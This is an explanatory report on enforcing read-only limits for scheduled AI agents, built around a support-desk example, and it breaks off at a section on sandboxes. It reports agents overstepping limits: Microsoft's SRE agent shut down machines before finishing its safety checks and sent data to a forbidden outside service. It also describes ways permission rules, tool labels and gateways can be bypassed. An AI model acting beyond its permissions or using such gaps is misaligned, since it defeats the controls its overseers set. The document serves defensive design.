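# Enforcing read-only access for automated agents at save time and at execution time

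## Automated agents, their saved configuration and the moment they act

An automated agent is software in which a language model chooses and calls tools, often on a schedule with nobody watching. A tool is a named function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as one that searches a database, sends an email or changes a customer's record. Each request by the agent to run a tool is a tool call. Many organisations want some of their agents to read data without changing anything. Software can check for that restriction when someone saves the agent's settings, when the agent acts, or both. The choice matters because the settings, tools and rules can all change between the save and the action.

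Such agents are now ordinary commercial products. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that a team builds once, shares, and then runs on a schedule or from another program. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, designers intend these systems to work without continuous human intervention and define in advance the conditions, or triggers, for them to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which carry out actions.

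An agent's configuration is the set of stored settings that define it, including its tools, credentials, schedule and read-only flag. Anthropic uses the word similarly in its documentation of scheduled tasks for the coding agent Claude Code, where a scheduled task is "a saved Claude Code configuration" made up of a prompt, the code repositories the agent works in and its connections to outside services, with one or more triggers attached. A credential is the account, key or token the agent uses to reach a service. Its permissions are set at the service. The configuration may name the account, but the service's administrator decides what that account may do.

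A policy is a set of rules about which configurations and actions an organisation allows. It usually has several layers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, distinguishes between user settings, which hold personal preferences; project settings, which determine the available tools and the commands that need approval; and organisation settings, which no project can override. The same agent can therefore run under different policies in two departments.

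Save time is when someone stores, publishes, compiles or approves a configuration. These steps can happen at different times. For example, OpenAI's editor saves changes to a shared draft automatically, and publishing a new version is a separate step. The step that matters for a check is the one after which runs use the new settings. Execution time is the period in which the agent runs and its tool calls take effect. It may last minutes or hours and include dozens of calls.

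### A support desk's morning report

For example, a support desk manager wants a summary of the previous day's tickets every morning. A team member, the author, sets up an agent that runs daily at 06:00, looks through the tickets and writes the report. The ticket system offers three tools: `search_tickets` returns the tickets that match a query, `read_ticket` returns the full text of one ticket, and `update_ticket` changes a ticket's status, assignee or text. The report needs only the first two, but the author connected the whole ticket system, including `update_ticket`, and so switched on the read-only flag.

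A scheduled task can easily end up with more access than it needs. Anthropic's form for creating one includes all of the user's connected services by default, with both read and write access, and the user has to remove any that the task does not need.

| Stored item | Setting | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Summarise yesterday's tickets for the manager | The author and other editors |
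| Tools | `search_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `update_ticket` | The author and other editors choose them; the tool provider can change what they do |
| Credential | A service account (one that belongs to a program, not a person) at the ticket system | The author picks the account; the ticket system's administrator sets its permissions |
| Schedule | Every day at 06:00 | The author and other editors |
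| Read-only flag | On | The author, other editors, or a script that imports configurations |

The policy is separate from the configuration. An administrator wrote it for every agent in the company, and it says that an agent with the read-only flag must not change any ticket. The agent's run ends with the text of the finished report, which the software hosting the agent mails to the manager, so the agent needs no tool for delivery.

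### From the stored record to the changed ticket

Between runs, the agent is a stored record. At 06:00 each morning a scheduler, a program that keeps a list of times and jobs, finds the record due and starts a run. The scheduler does not search or update any tickets itself. Docker, a maker of developer software, documents the same division in its own scheduler for agents. When a schedule comes due, the scheduler hands the stored instruction to the agent, which then decides how to act with its normal tools and permissions. Microsoft's *Scheduled tasks* describes a monitoring agent that works the same way. Every run opens a new conversation thread, in which the agent plans its approach, queries its data sources and writes a summary. Because the schedule fixes the time and the task but not the tool calls, an identical configuration can produce different calls on two mornings, since the tickets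 differ and the model may choose differently.

When a run starts, the host (the program that runs the model and holds its connections) loads the configuration and finds out which tools exist. Many hosts do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under the *Tools* section of the MCP specification (2026), the host requests a list of tools from the provider's server, which returns each tool's name, description, expected inputs and sometimes labels about its behaviour. The host passes these descriptions to the model together with the author's instructions.

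The model can act on tickets only by producing structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as `search_tickets` with yesterday's date. The host reads that text, sends the request to the ticket system's tool server and returns the result to the model, which then picks another tool or writes the report. If the model reads a ticket in which the customer reports the problem solved, it might pick `update_ticket` to close it. This request has the same form as a search. The host sends it with the agent's credential, and the ticket system checks that credential and writes the new status to the database. The commit point is the last moment at which the ticket system can refuse the change. After that, any correction requires a second write.

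The software around the model determines whether a call is stopped. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows. An instruction telling the support-desk agent to leave tickets alone therefore can't block a call that would change them. The read-only flag can block the call if a program along the call's path checks the flag.

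### Who can change the stored items

People other than the author can often change an agent's configuration. The owner of an OpenAI workspace agent can let colleagues edit the shared draft, configure its apps and publish new versions. The owner can also give this access to a whole group, and anyone who joins the group later gets it without any change to the agent. Republishing an earlier version also changes the configuration, because it restores all of that version's settings in one step, under whatever policy applies when it is republished.

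Administrators can change what an agent can do without opening its page. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), they can choose which apps and actions are available in the workspace and limit the parameters that any agent may pass to an app. Anthropic gives an organisation's owners a switch that stops all existing scheduled tasks. Administrators also manage the accounts behind the credentials, where products differ in ways that an agent's author could easily miss. On Redpanda's data platform, each scheduled agent run acts as the person who created the trigger, even after somebody edits the schedule. The run carries that person's identity but not their group memberships. If a policy grants access to the group "support", a member of the group can therefore make a call that their own agent cannot make in a scheduled run.

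The tool provider is outside the company. Under MCP, the list of tools "MAY change over time", and it may also vary with the credential the host presents. The server should announce changes, but only to hosts that have opened a channel for such notices, and an agent between runs may not have one open. OpenAI advises administrators to decide in advance whether new actions from an app should become available automatically or wait for review. With the automatic setting, the maker of the ticket system could add a fourth tool overnight. It could also change what `read_ticket` does without renaming it, and the stored configuration would look the same.

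Scripts can write the same records without anyone using a form. A company may use an import script to copy agents from a test system to the live one, or to restore them from a backup. If the script writes directly to the database, it bypasses any check that runs only when someone saves in the editor. Files in a code repository can also change an agent's tools. Anthropic allows a scheduled task with a single repository to use a tool server from a settings file in that repository, and every run starts with a fresh copy of the repository. If a developer merges a change to that file on Tuesday, Wednesday's run may have different tools, although the task itself shows no edit.

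Agents can also write configurations. In Claude Code, a user can run a command and describe a scheduled task in conversation. The agent asks about the timing and instructions, then saves the task. The user can also have the agent update an existing task through the same command. Anthropic does not offer this command inside cloud sessions, where these scheduled tasks run, so a run cannot use it to rewrite its own task. Permission rules can also accumulate during ordinary work. When a user approves certain kinds of command and tells Claude Code not to ask again, it writes a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions in that repository.

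### Two questions, and the time between them

Because so many people and programs can alter the stored items, whether a configuration respects the read-only rule when it is saved is a separate question from whether an action respects the rule when it is executed.

For the support desk, a save-time check inspects the read-only flag, the list of tools and the account. No ticket is at risk yet, and the right result is debatable. A strict check would reject the configuration because `update_ticket` is on the list. A lenient check would accept it because the flag is on, and would rely on the host to refuse any call to `update_ticket`. An execution-time check examines a single call and its arguments under the permissions and policy in force at that moment.

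*Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime for agents (the software that carries out their calls) that makes a similar distinction between registration and authorisation. Registration determines whether the model can see and call a tool, and authorisation determines whether a particular call may go ahead in the current context. An operator can shorten the list of visible tools, but the runtime still treats the decision about each call as the real boundary. This corresponds only loosely to save time and execution time, since a runtime can register tools long after someone saves the configuration. Still, it shows why the presence of `update_ticket` on the agent's list is little indication of whether this morning's call should succeed.

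Someone who edits an agent and runs it straight away will hardly notice the difference between checking access at save time and checking it at execution time, because little can change in a few seconds. A schedule lengthens the interval. For example, an agent saved on Friday afternoon might first run at 06:00 on Saturday, and if nobody edits it, a run three months later still relies on Friday's check. Anthropic accepts schedules as frequent as once an hour, so a single save could lead to more than 2,000 runs in ninety days. According to its documentation, the agent carries out the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt cannot serve as consent to actions during the run, because the trigger proves only that an authorised session stored it earlier. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a study of approvals that lapse before an agent acts on them, starts from the same interval,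 during which checks can become outdated.

Scheduling also removes the person who might have caught a mistake. The Model Context Protocol recommends that there always be a human able to deny a tool call, and OpenAI's agents by default ask before every write to an app. But at 06:00 nobody is at the support desk to approve a request. An agent that waits for an answer produces no report, so its author has a practical reason to choose the setting under which it never asks. Actions in an unattended run can still be checked. In Anthropic's cloud runs, a second model acting as a classifier normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval, and a run still stops for a person in some cases, such as after repeated blocks.

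Logs help only after a write has taken effect, and someone has to check them. OpenAI gives administrators an audit log of every change to every agent and a trace of every run, which an investigator could use to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's run history flags only runs that failed or that someone cancelled, and the status shows how the session ended, regardless of what the agent did in it. If the support-desk agent had closed forty tickets while preparing the summary, the run would appear as a success and the manager would get the report as usual.

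## What counts as read-only

A rule against changing tickets needs to define what counts as a change. Closing forty tickets breaks the rule. But in some ticket systems, opening a ticket also clears its "unread" mark, and neither the agent's read-only flag nor the company's policy specifies whether that counts as a change.

A write is a change outside the agent's working memory that outlives the run. Working memory is the text the model works with during a run, plus anything the host stores for it and discards when the run ends. A change counts as a write whether a tool makes it directly or causes another program to make it. The log entries a service makes for the requests it receives are an exception, because almost every service keeps such logs, and if they counted, almost no call would be a read.

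The official C# library for MCP applies a similar test. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, read-only tools have no side effects beyond the use of computing resources, and they don't create, update or delete data "in any system". Taken literally, that rules out creating even a temporary file. The protocol's general schema is looser. It defines a read-only tool as one that "does not modify its environment", and each provider has to decide what counts as the environment.

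### Hard cases

A tool that marks a message as seen when fetching it performs a write, even if the tool is named `read_ticket`. The mark remains after the run ends, so a support worker who filters for unread tickets each morning would miss every ticket the agent had opened at 06:00. The provider may regard the mark as a display detail and label the tool read-only in good faith. An organisation can allow the change, but its policy should then name the exception, or two checks may treat the same call differently.

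A database query written in SQL can change data even if it begins with `SELECT`, the keyword for requesting data, because it can call a function stored in the database that updates rows. A check that looks only at the first word would let the query through. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, that accepts a whole query as text. A tool of this kind could read on one call and write on the next, so a single label for it has to describe the most it can do. Restricting the database account's permissions is usually better, but some databases can run a stored function with its owner's permissions, so an account that isn't allowed to update a table could still change it through the function.

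Saving intermediate results to a scratch file does not count as a write if the host deletes the file at the end of the run and no other program acts on it before then, because the file only extends the agent's working memory. Otherwise, it counts as a write. IBM's guidance on labelling tools is stricter. In one example, IBM labels a tool that reads configuration but may modify a cache as "not read-only" and "not destructive".

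A general shell can't count as read-only because it runs any command the model types, although many individual commands can. Docker's *Permissions* describes a runtime that labels each command as safe (such as `ls`, which lists files), destructive (such as `rm -rf`, which deletes them) or unknown. Sorting commands by their first word can let destructive ones through. For example, Docker's sample rules for a "safe shell agent" allow any command that starts with `find`, which searches for files but also has an option to delete them.

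Saving an email draft is a write even if nobody sends it, because the mail system stores the draft and a colleague could send it later. It overwrites nothing, so a policy might reasonably treat it more leniently than an edit. The support desk's finished report is different, because the host delivers it without a tool call.

A read-only agent might ask a second agent to close a ticket. The request is only a message, but the ticket changes as a result, so the call is a write. A tool that passes requests to another agent therefore needs a label that covers everything the other agent can do. Docker's runtime partly addresses this problem by having a sub-agent's session inherit the safety mode of the session that started it. The runtime can't apply that mode to an agent outside it, such as one that another company operates.

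A ban on writes stops an agent from changing data but not from disclosing it. An agent that can read private tickets and also contact outside servers could leak a ticket's contents without altering a record. Similarly, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) argue on their blog that a tool that searches emails is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent has.

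### Read-only tools, agents and credentials

People use "read-only" for a tool that only reads, an agent with no tools that can write, and a credential that cannot write. Because different people control the tool, the agent and the account, the support-desk agent can be read-only in one sense and not in another. The table assumes that no program checks the agent's read-only flag.

| Arrangement | Does the agent lack writing tools? | Is the account unable to write? | If the model tries to close a ticket |
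|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as the author saved it | No | No | The ticket closes |
| The author removes `update_ticket` | Yes | No | The model has no tool for it, though the account would allow the change |
| The administrator withdraws the account's write permission, and `update_ticket` stays | No | Yes | The ticket system refuses the call |

Removing `update_ticket` helps only as long as the remaining tools only read. If the provider changes `read_ticket` so that it clears the unread mark, the agent can write again through a tool that still sounds read-only, and the ticket system accepts the write because the account still has write permission. If the account were read-only, the ticket system could reject the write.

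A read-only account gives strong protection only if it is the account used to reach the data. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, warns that a tool server often acts with its own credentials on behalf of many callers. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because a caller may get it to use permissions the caller lacks. If the ticket system's tool server connects to the database through its own powerful account and does not check what each caller may do, the support-desk agent's limited account restricts very little. The foundation recommends limiting the server's token to what its tools need and separating write paths from read paths.

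GitHub lets users limit both the tools an agent sees and the permissions of its token. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that its tool server can hide tools that the user's token doesn't have permission to use. The server also has a read-only mode, which users turn on through a connection setting. GitHub says an agent in this mode can read issues, pull requests and code but can't push changes. The mode removes tools from the list but doesn't change the token's permissions. About 17% of users enable it, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers.

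Such a mode can also fail without any sign in the settings. *Read-Only Mode Fix*, a set of developer notes from the database company Neon reproduced in the tool directory Glama, describes a server that had a working filter for read-only sessions. The filter never took effect because the code that set up each session always recorded the read-only flag as false, so users who asked for a read-only connection got the full list of tools. Only a restricted credential or a check elsewhere could then have stopped a write.

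### Who labels a tool

Any check on the tool list depends on knowing which tools write. Most software gets this from tool annotations, which are labels supplied with a tool that mark it as, for example, read-only. MCP has had them since its March 2025 revision. `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool does not modify its environment. `destructiveHint`, which applies only to tools that are not read-only, is true if the tool may delete or overwrite things and false if it only adds to them. `search_tickets` should have `readOnlyHint` set to true. `update_ticket` should have `readOnlyHint` set to false and `destructiveHint` set to true, because it can replace a ticket's text.

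Both labels are optional. If a provider supplies neither, a client (the part of the host that talks to the server) should assume by default that the tool writes and may destroy data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The word "hint" in the names is deliberate. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the same party writes both the label and the code behind it, and the client sees only the label. A server's developer can deliberately label a tool read-only when it deletes files, or mislabel a tool by mistake, as with the unread mark. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. The maintainers compromised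 by making every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A company might reasonably rely on labels from a server that its own staff run and ignore those from a stranger's server. But most clients don't draw this distinction, and trust any server that someone has installed.

Labels can come from parties other than the provider:

- A platform that connects agents to many services can set them. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes labels that the company derives from a field declaring what each action does, such as reading or writing. This gives consistent labels across services, though each one still depends on a correct declaration.
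- An outside firm can classify tools independently. PolicyLayer reports that it has classified more than 18,000 from their names, descriptions and input formats. Since the provider writes all of these, the method can expose a label that contradicts the description, but not a description that misrepresents the code.
- An administrator can label tools locally. Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, discusses a proposal by Tim Kellogg to mark every tool that exposes an agent to untrusted instructions and every tool that can take a critical action, so that an agent can avoid combining them. An administrator could record writes in the same way, and would know which changes the organisation cares about.

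All of these methods give a tool one fixed label, which suits `search_tickets` but not a shell or `execute_sql`. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the protocol should include annotations computed at run time.

### Google Cloud's deny rule

An organisation can turn a label into an enforced rule. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a deny policy that an administrator can attach to a whole organisation, a folder or a single project. It applies to the permission to call MCP tools, and its condition is one line:

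`api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false`

When an agent calls a tool, Google Cloud checks the attribute `tool.isReadOnly` and treats a missing value as `false`. If the value is `false`, it refuses the call and returns an error to the client, so the rule blocks any tool not explicitly marked `true`. In Google's example, the rule applies to everyone, whether or not an agent has a read-only flag. Administrators can also write conditions on the tool's name, the service or the identity of the client application.

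A system fails closed if it refuses an action when the information needed to decide is missing or unclear. Google's rule fails closed when the mark is missing. GitHub's read-only mode does the same, according to code reproduced in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*. The server keeps a tool on the list only if the tool has annotations and its read-only hint is true.

The rule works only if the provider marks each tool correctly. If the provider marks a tool as read-only but the tool updates a row, Google Cloud finds the value "true" and the rule does not apply. The condition doesn't examine the tool's code, the arguments of the call or the state of the data afterwards. If the provider marks a tool that only reads data as "false", the agent loses a useful tool, but no data changes.

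Google Cloud checks these attributes only for the permission to call MCP tools, and an administrator can't combine them with other permissions in a deny policy. A program that uses the same database's ordinary interface needs a separate restriction, most obviously on the program's account.

### Comparing the label with the behaviour

Running a tool and observing what it does can reveal a wrong label. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system built to do this before an organisation admits a tool. The system collects evidence at four levels. The first is the provider's description, which it treats as an unproven claim. The second is a trace of the tool's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. The third is a record of the tool's effects when run with representative inputs against mock versions of outside services. The fourth is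 an analysis of the source code, where it is available.

ToolGuardian then compares the description with the effects in the trial run. Suppose the description of `read_ticket` mentions only returning text, but the mock ticket system receives a request to clear the unread mark. ToolGuardian would record a mismatch, then apply a separate set of rules to determine whether to reject the tool, restrict it or issue a warning. These rules are written in a logic language, so the same facts always lead to the same decision and an auditor can trace the reason.

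The system was tested on eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions. The table shows how the logic rules performed as evidence accumulated. The F1 score combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of malicious tools rejected, and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools rejected (of 8) | Accuracy | F1 |
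|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Plus operating-system traces | 5 | 0 | 81% | 0.77 |
| Plus effects in trial runs | 6 | 0 | 88% | 0.86 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 81% | 0.82 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many benign tools as malicious ones. With observed behaviour, they could distinguish the two. The source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in legitimate ones, including a terminal controller that the rules then rejected.

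The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the system's performance because they count restricted admission as acceptance. At the best level, the rules restricted all eight benign tools, and they did not admit any benign tool freely at any level. For a support desk, this might mean that someone still has to review a reading tool.

The experiment also tested more than read-only labels. Only two of the malicious variants altered or deleted project records without authorisation, and most of the others sent data or signals to outside machines. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how often such a system would catch a write by a supposedly read-only tool. In a separate test, Ravindran and Deochake applied rules to individual calls and short sequences of calls, and classified all 20 scenarios correctly. They caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules.

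Trial runs reveal only the behaviour that the test inputs trigger. A tool that writes only when a ticket is older than a certain age would pass if every test ticket was new. Source analysis could find that branch, but a company that connects to a vendor's hosted ticket system usually can't inspect the vendor's code.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) enforces the declaration. It gives each MCP server a list of the resources it may use, such as files and network addresses, and blocks access to everything else while the server runs. The researchers generated these lists automatically from source code and sent 96 to the servers' developers. According to the developers who replied, 80.9% were correct without changes. A false declaration of this kind does less harm because the server can't exceed it. But the method doesn't stop misuse within the permitted resources. A ticket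 server needs a network connection to the ticket system whether it reads or writes, so permission to connect may allow both.

### Allow lists and deny lists

An agent with an allow list can use only the listed tools, while an agent with a deny list can use any tool not listed. For the support desk's three tools, allowing `search_tickets` and `read_ticket` has the same effect as denying `update_ticket`. But if the ticket system's maker adds a fourth tool, `merge_tickets`, with no annotations, the agent with the deny list can use it immediately and the agent with the allow list can't, even though nobody using either list has made a decision about the new tool.

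Google's deny rule works like an allow list because it permits only tools that the provider has labelled read-only. It would block `merge_tickets` until the provider added that label.

Docker's runtime checks a deny list first, then an allow list, then a list of calls that need a person's approval. Its sample configuration for a read-only agent allows five reading tools by name and denies two file-writing tools and the shell. A new, unlabelled tool matches neither list, so the outcome depends on the session's safety mode. In "strict" and "balanced" modes, the runtime asks the user; in "autonomous", it runs the tool; and in "restricted", which Docker designed for unattended runs, it refuses the tool without asking.

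Name patterns weaken an allow list. Docker lets an author allow every tool whose name starts with `read_`, which saves work when a provider adds more readers but also admits any future tool with that prefix, even if it can write. The provider chooses the names, so a name pattern deserves no more trust than the provider's annotations. Deny patterns can miss new tools that change data. Docker's example for GitHub blocks tools whose names start with `github_delete_` or `github_close_`, which wouldn't match a new tool that merges or renames something.

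If the ticket system's provider supplies no annotations, a rule that fails closed, like Google's, also blocks `search_tickets` and `read_ticket`, so the manager gets no report. Someone under pressure to restore the report may switch to a more permissive mode for every tool. It would be safer for the administrator to examine the two tools and allow them by name, which takes a few minutes for three tools and much longer for several hundred.

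A deny list is useful alongside an allow list for actions that no agent should take. In Docker's runtime, a user's general deny rule overrides any allow rule in an agent's configuration, so the agent's author can't lift the ban by mistake. However, Docker warns that its software enforces these permissions on the client side, and that users should not rely on them as a security boundary against an untrusted agent.

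## The places where a write can be blocked

Docker's warning concerns only the program on the agent's side of the connection. Suppose the support-desk agent tries to close a ticket with `update_ticket` at 06:00. An organisation can try to stop that write in six places: the instructions to the model, the list of tools the host shows it, the program that dispatches its calls, a gateway in front of the tool servers, a sandbox around the running processes, and the ticket system itself, which checks the account's permissions. Different information about the call is available at each place, and different people can switch off the controls there.

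### Instructions to the model

The simplest measure is to instruct the agent not to change any ticket. This often works, but the instruction is only part of the model's input, which also includes the text of every ticket the model opens. No program checks tool calls against the instruction, so if the model calls `update_ticket` anyway, the host sends the call.

Microsoft describes such a failure in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Nobody had attacked it, and it had valid permission for the shutdown. No program outside the model made the shutdown wait for the remaining checks. In another case, the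 agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network did not block the request.

Microsoft expects better models to make such mistakes less often, but not to limit the damage when they make one. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

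Anyone who can edit the agent's instructions can delete the sentence that forbids writes, and text in a customer's ticket may lead the agent to ignore it. The sentence is still worth including, because an agent that doesn't attempt forbidden calls wastes less of its run on refusals.

### The list of tools

If the host leaves `update_ticket` off the list of tools it passes to the model, the model has no description of the tool and will rarely try to call it. OpenClaw, an assistant that people can reach through chat services such as Slack and WhatsApp, uses this method in read-only sessions for its own file-changing tools, `edit`, `write` and `apply_patch`. It blocks `exec`, which runs shell commands, by refusing the call when it is made.

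Claude Code can also remove a tool from the model's context, which Anthropic says happens when a deny rule names the whole tool. A rule that covers only some uses leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. An administrator who never wants the support-desk agent to change a ticket can deny `update_ticket` entirely, but permitting some uses of a tool requires leaving it visible and relying on a check of each call.

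A model may try to call a tool that isn't on its list, for example because a document mentions it. So hiding a tool is safe only if the host also refuses calls to tools it hasn't offered.

The list doesn't prevent writes through other tools that remain available. OpenClaw's policy filters tools by name, not by effect, so a policy that denies `write` and allows `exec` still lets a shell command change a file. The list may also cover only some of the tools in use. When OpenClaw hands work to another agent program, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that program can keep its own tools and apply its own permissions.

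Anyone who can edit the support-desk agent can restore `update_ticket` with one change. An organisation can prevent this by keeping the rule that shortens the list somewhere those editors can't change it.

### The program that dispatches calls

The host receives each call with its arguments before sending it anywhere, so a rule on the host can distinguish two uses of the same tool.

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud, an author can't add an exception for a command that only lists files. Docker's runtime protects a user's general deny rules in the same way. In Claude Code, one deny rule can cover every tool from every MCP server, but an allow rule must name a particular server before it can use a wildcard.

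Developers who build their own agents on the same software can easily misread its `allowed_tools` setting. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the setting lists the tools that run without a request for approval, but doesn't exclude other tools. A call to an unlisted tool passes to the session's permission mode, and `bypassPermissions` mode approves it. In that mode, an agent with only `Read` listed can still edit files and run any command. For an unattended agent, `dontAsk` mode is safer because it denies every call that a rule or other control hasn't approved in advance.

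Claude Code's plan mode comes closest to a read-only setting. The agent can read files and run read-only shell commands to explore a project, but it doesn't edit the source files. Claude Code identifies read-only commands using a list that users can't change, and it checks a command's options as well as its name. For example, it treats an ordinary `find` search as read-only, but not one that deletes files. If it can't fully analyse a command, it asks for approval.

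Plan mode also limits hooks, which are programs that a user or company adds to inspect tool calls. Outside plan mode, a hook can approve a call that would otherwise need a person's permission. In plan mode, its approval has no effect on file edits or other calls that aren't read-only. But plan mode is meant to come before the real work, and it ends when a person or a hook approves the plan, so an unattended agent could leave the mode without anyone deciding that it should. For the morning report, `dontAsk` with a short list of reading tools is a better fit.

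The host can check the text of a call but not its effects. Before comparing a shell command with its rules, Claude Code splits compound commands into parts and removes some common wrappers. An agent can still start the same program in other ways, and Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind is not a security boundary. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for a framework whose agents handle undisclosed security reports, calls such deny patterns "advisory" for the same reason. A rule that denies `update_ticket` doesn't have this weakness, because a tool call has to give the tool's exact name. But the host still can't check what a ticket server does after receiving a call to `read_ticket`.

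Several people may be able to loosen these rules:

- Users and project maintainers can write their own, but a denial at any level overrides permission at every other level. Administrators can deploy managed settings, which take precedence over users' files and command-line options.
- On a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, a user can install an extension, which Anthropic calls a mod, that approves calls a deny rule would refuse.
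- A developer's program can change the permission mode during a session, and the new mode applies to every later tool request.

### GitLab's three modes

GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, checks tool calls against rules that administrators set. GitLab (2026) describes the problem these rules address: once a project has admitted an agent, the agent can typically write, delete and push changes before anyone reviews them. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools into those that read, write and delete, and gives administrators three modes for each tool:

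- Always Allow runs the tool without asking.
- Always Ask pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it.
- Always Deny blocks the tool and hides it from the agent. If the agent's plan depends on the tool, the agent gets an error.

By default, GitLab allows tools that read and asks before running tools that write or delete. The owner of a top-level group can change the mode for all its projects, and a project's maintainer can make it stricter but not looser. According to the documentation, however, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow, which is hard to reconcile with asking before writes. An administrator who wants a tool blocked should therefore set its mode explicitly.

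GitLab also offers flows, which are automated multi-step tasks such as reviewing code. GitLab enforces the three modes for flows that run in an editor, but states that the modes "have no effect" for flows that run in CI/CD runners, the machines that carry out automated jobs such as tests. A flow on a runner could therefore use a writing tool that an administrator had set to Always Deny. An earlier version of GitLab's page described the feature as applying to flows in general, without this exception.

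The exception covers the kind of agent most like the morning report, since a job in a runner usually runs unattended. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists sandboxing, scope restrictions and tool limits as the protections for such flows. An administrator who relies only on the governance page could therefore be checking the wrong settings.

GitLab's *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* reports that the server did not enforce the rules for local use in sessions started from the command line or an editor's chat, because it looked up the rules for web sessions instead. The server also accepted some permissions from the user's own software without limiting them to what the administrator had allowed.

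GitLab's engineers wrote a fix but put it behind a switch that was off by default. According to GitLab's *[FF] duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, they also knew of an error condition in which the administrator's denials would disappear, although the help page describes the system as failing closed, giving the agent no tools if the rules can't be resolved. They listed this gap among the problems to fix before turning the switch on. The feature is still in beta, so these faults may not last, but a company should test a denial in each kind of session it uses.

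### A gateway in front of the tool servers

A gateway is a separate program that receives tool calls from many hosts and passes on the ones it permits. Because the gateway doesn't run on the user's machine, a company can apply one policy whichever agent program an employee chooses. Google Cloud's deny rule similarly filters calls to Google Cloud's own tools.

The network company Cloudflare built WriteGuard for this purpose. Its internal MCP servers were all read-only at first, letting staff search tickets, code and the company wiki, but employees then wanted agents that could act. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that Cloudflare couldn't depend on controls in the agent programs, because they vary between programs and users can disable them. The number of servers behind the company's portal had also grown from 13 in April to 27, so building the same controls into each one would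 have meant repeated work and inconsistent results.

WriteGuard stores a risk tier for each tool and a setting that enables or disables it:

| Risk tier | Cloudflare's examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues, read a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment, update a field in an issue |
| Critical | Merge code, start a production deployment, delete records in bulk |

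The minimal-impact tier could cover the unread mark from the support desk. Cloudflare considers it a small write to mark a notification as read, so a company could allow that change without labeling the tool read-only.

When an agent calls a tool, WriteGuard looks up these settings before the tool's code runs. It passes a read through unchanged. For a permitted comment, it adds a note identifying the agent and records the action in an audit log. Cloudflare has disabled the tool that merges code because a merge usually starts a deployment and the company wants a person to decide. If an agent calls it, WriteGuard blocks the request and records the attempt.

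In Cloudflare's published example, the enabled setting applies to the tool for every agent. If the support desk disabled `update_ticket` to protect the morning report, a colleague's agent that is supposed to close tickets would lose it too. A rule for one agent would have to check the agent's identity. The risk tiers also depend on whoever assigns them. Cloudflare's own staff classify the tools, so the company doesn't have to trust an outside provider's label, but staff can still make mistakes.

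The more serious limitation is that a gateway can block only the calls that reach it. If the agent can also run a shell command that contacts the ticket system directly, the gateway never receives that request. Similarly, an action blocked through one tool in Microsoft's own agent was still possible through another channel, until Microsoft closed the gap.

In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) tries to remove such routes by putting the gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Many existing safety checks are libraries that run in the same process as the agent, so code in that process can skip or alter them. In Son's experimental system, the agent runs in a restricted environment where every operation that can have a side effect passes through the kernel's gateway.

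Even in a system designed for this purpose, six of the 59 paths Son listed from agents to system resources still bypassed the gateway. All six were requests that programs outside the restricted environment make to the kernel. An earlier version of the paper had claimed complete coverage of 123 paths. These are one researcher's tests of their own system, but the correction shows why a company should list the routes to a service before trusting a gateway in front of it. The delay from checking is rarely a reason to leave a route out. Son's fixed rules and audit record together added about 11 microseconds per call, compared with 358 milliseconds for a check by one of the language models.

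The gateway's administrator can switch off its policy, but an agent's author normally can't. The author may still be able to bypass the gateway by connecting the agent to a tool server at another address.

### The sandbox and the built-in file tools

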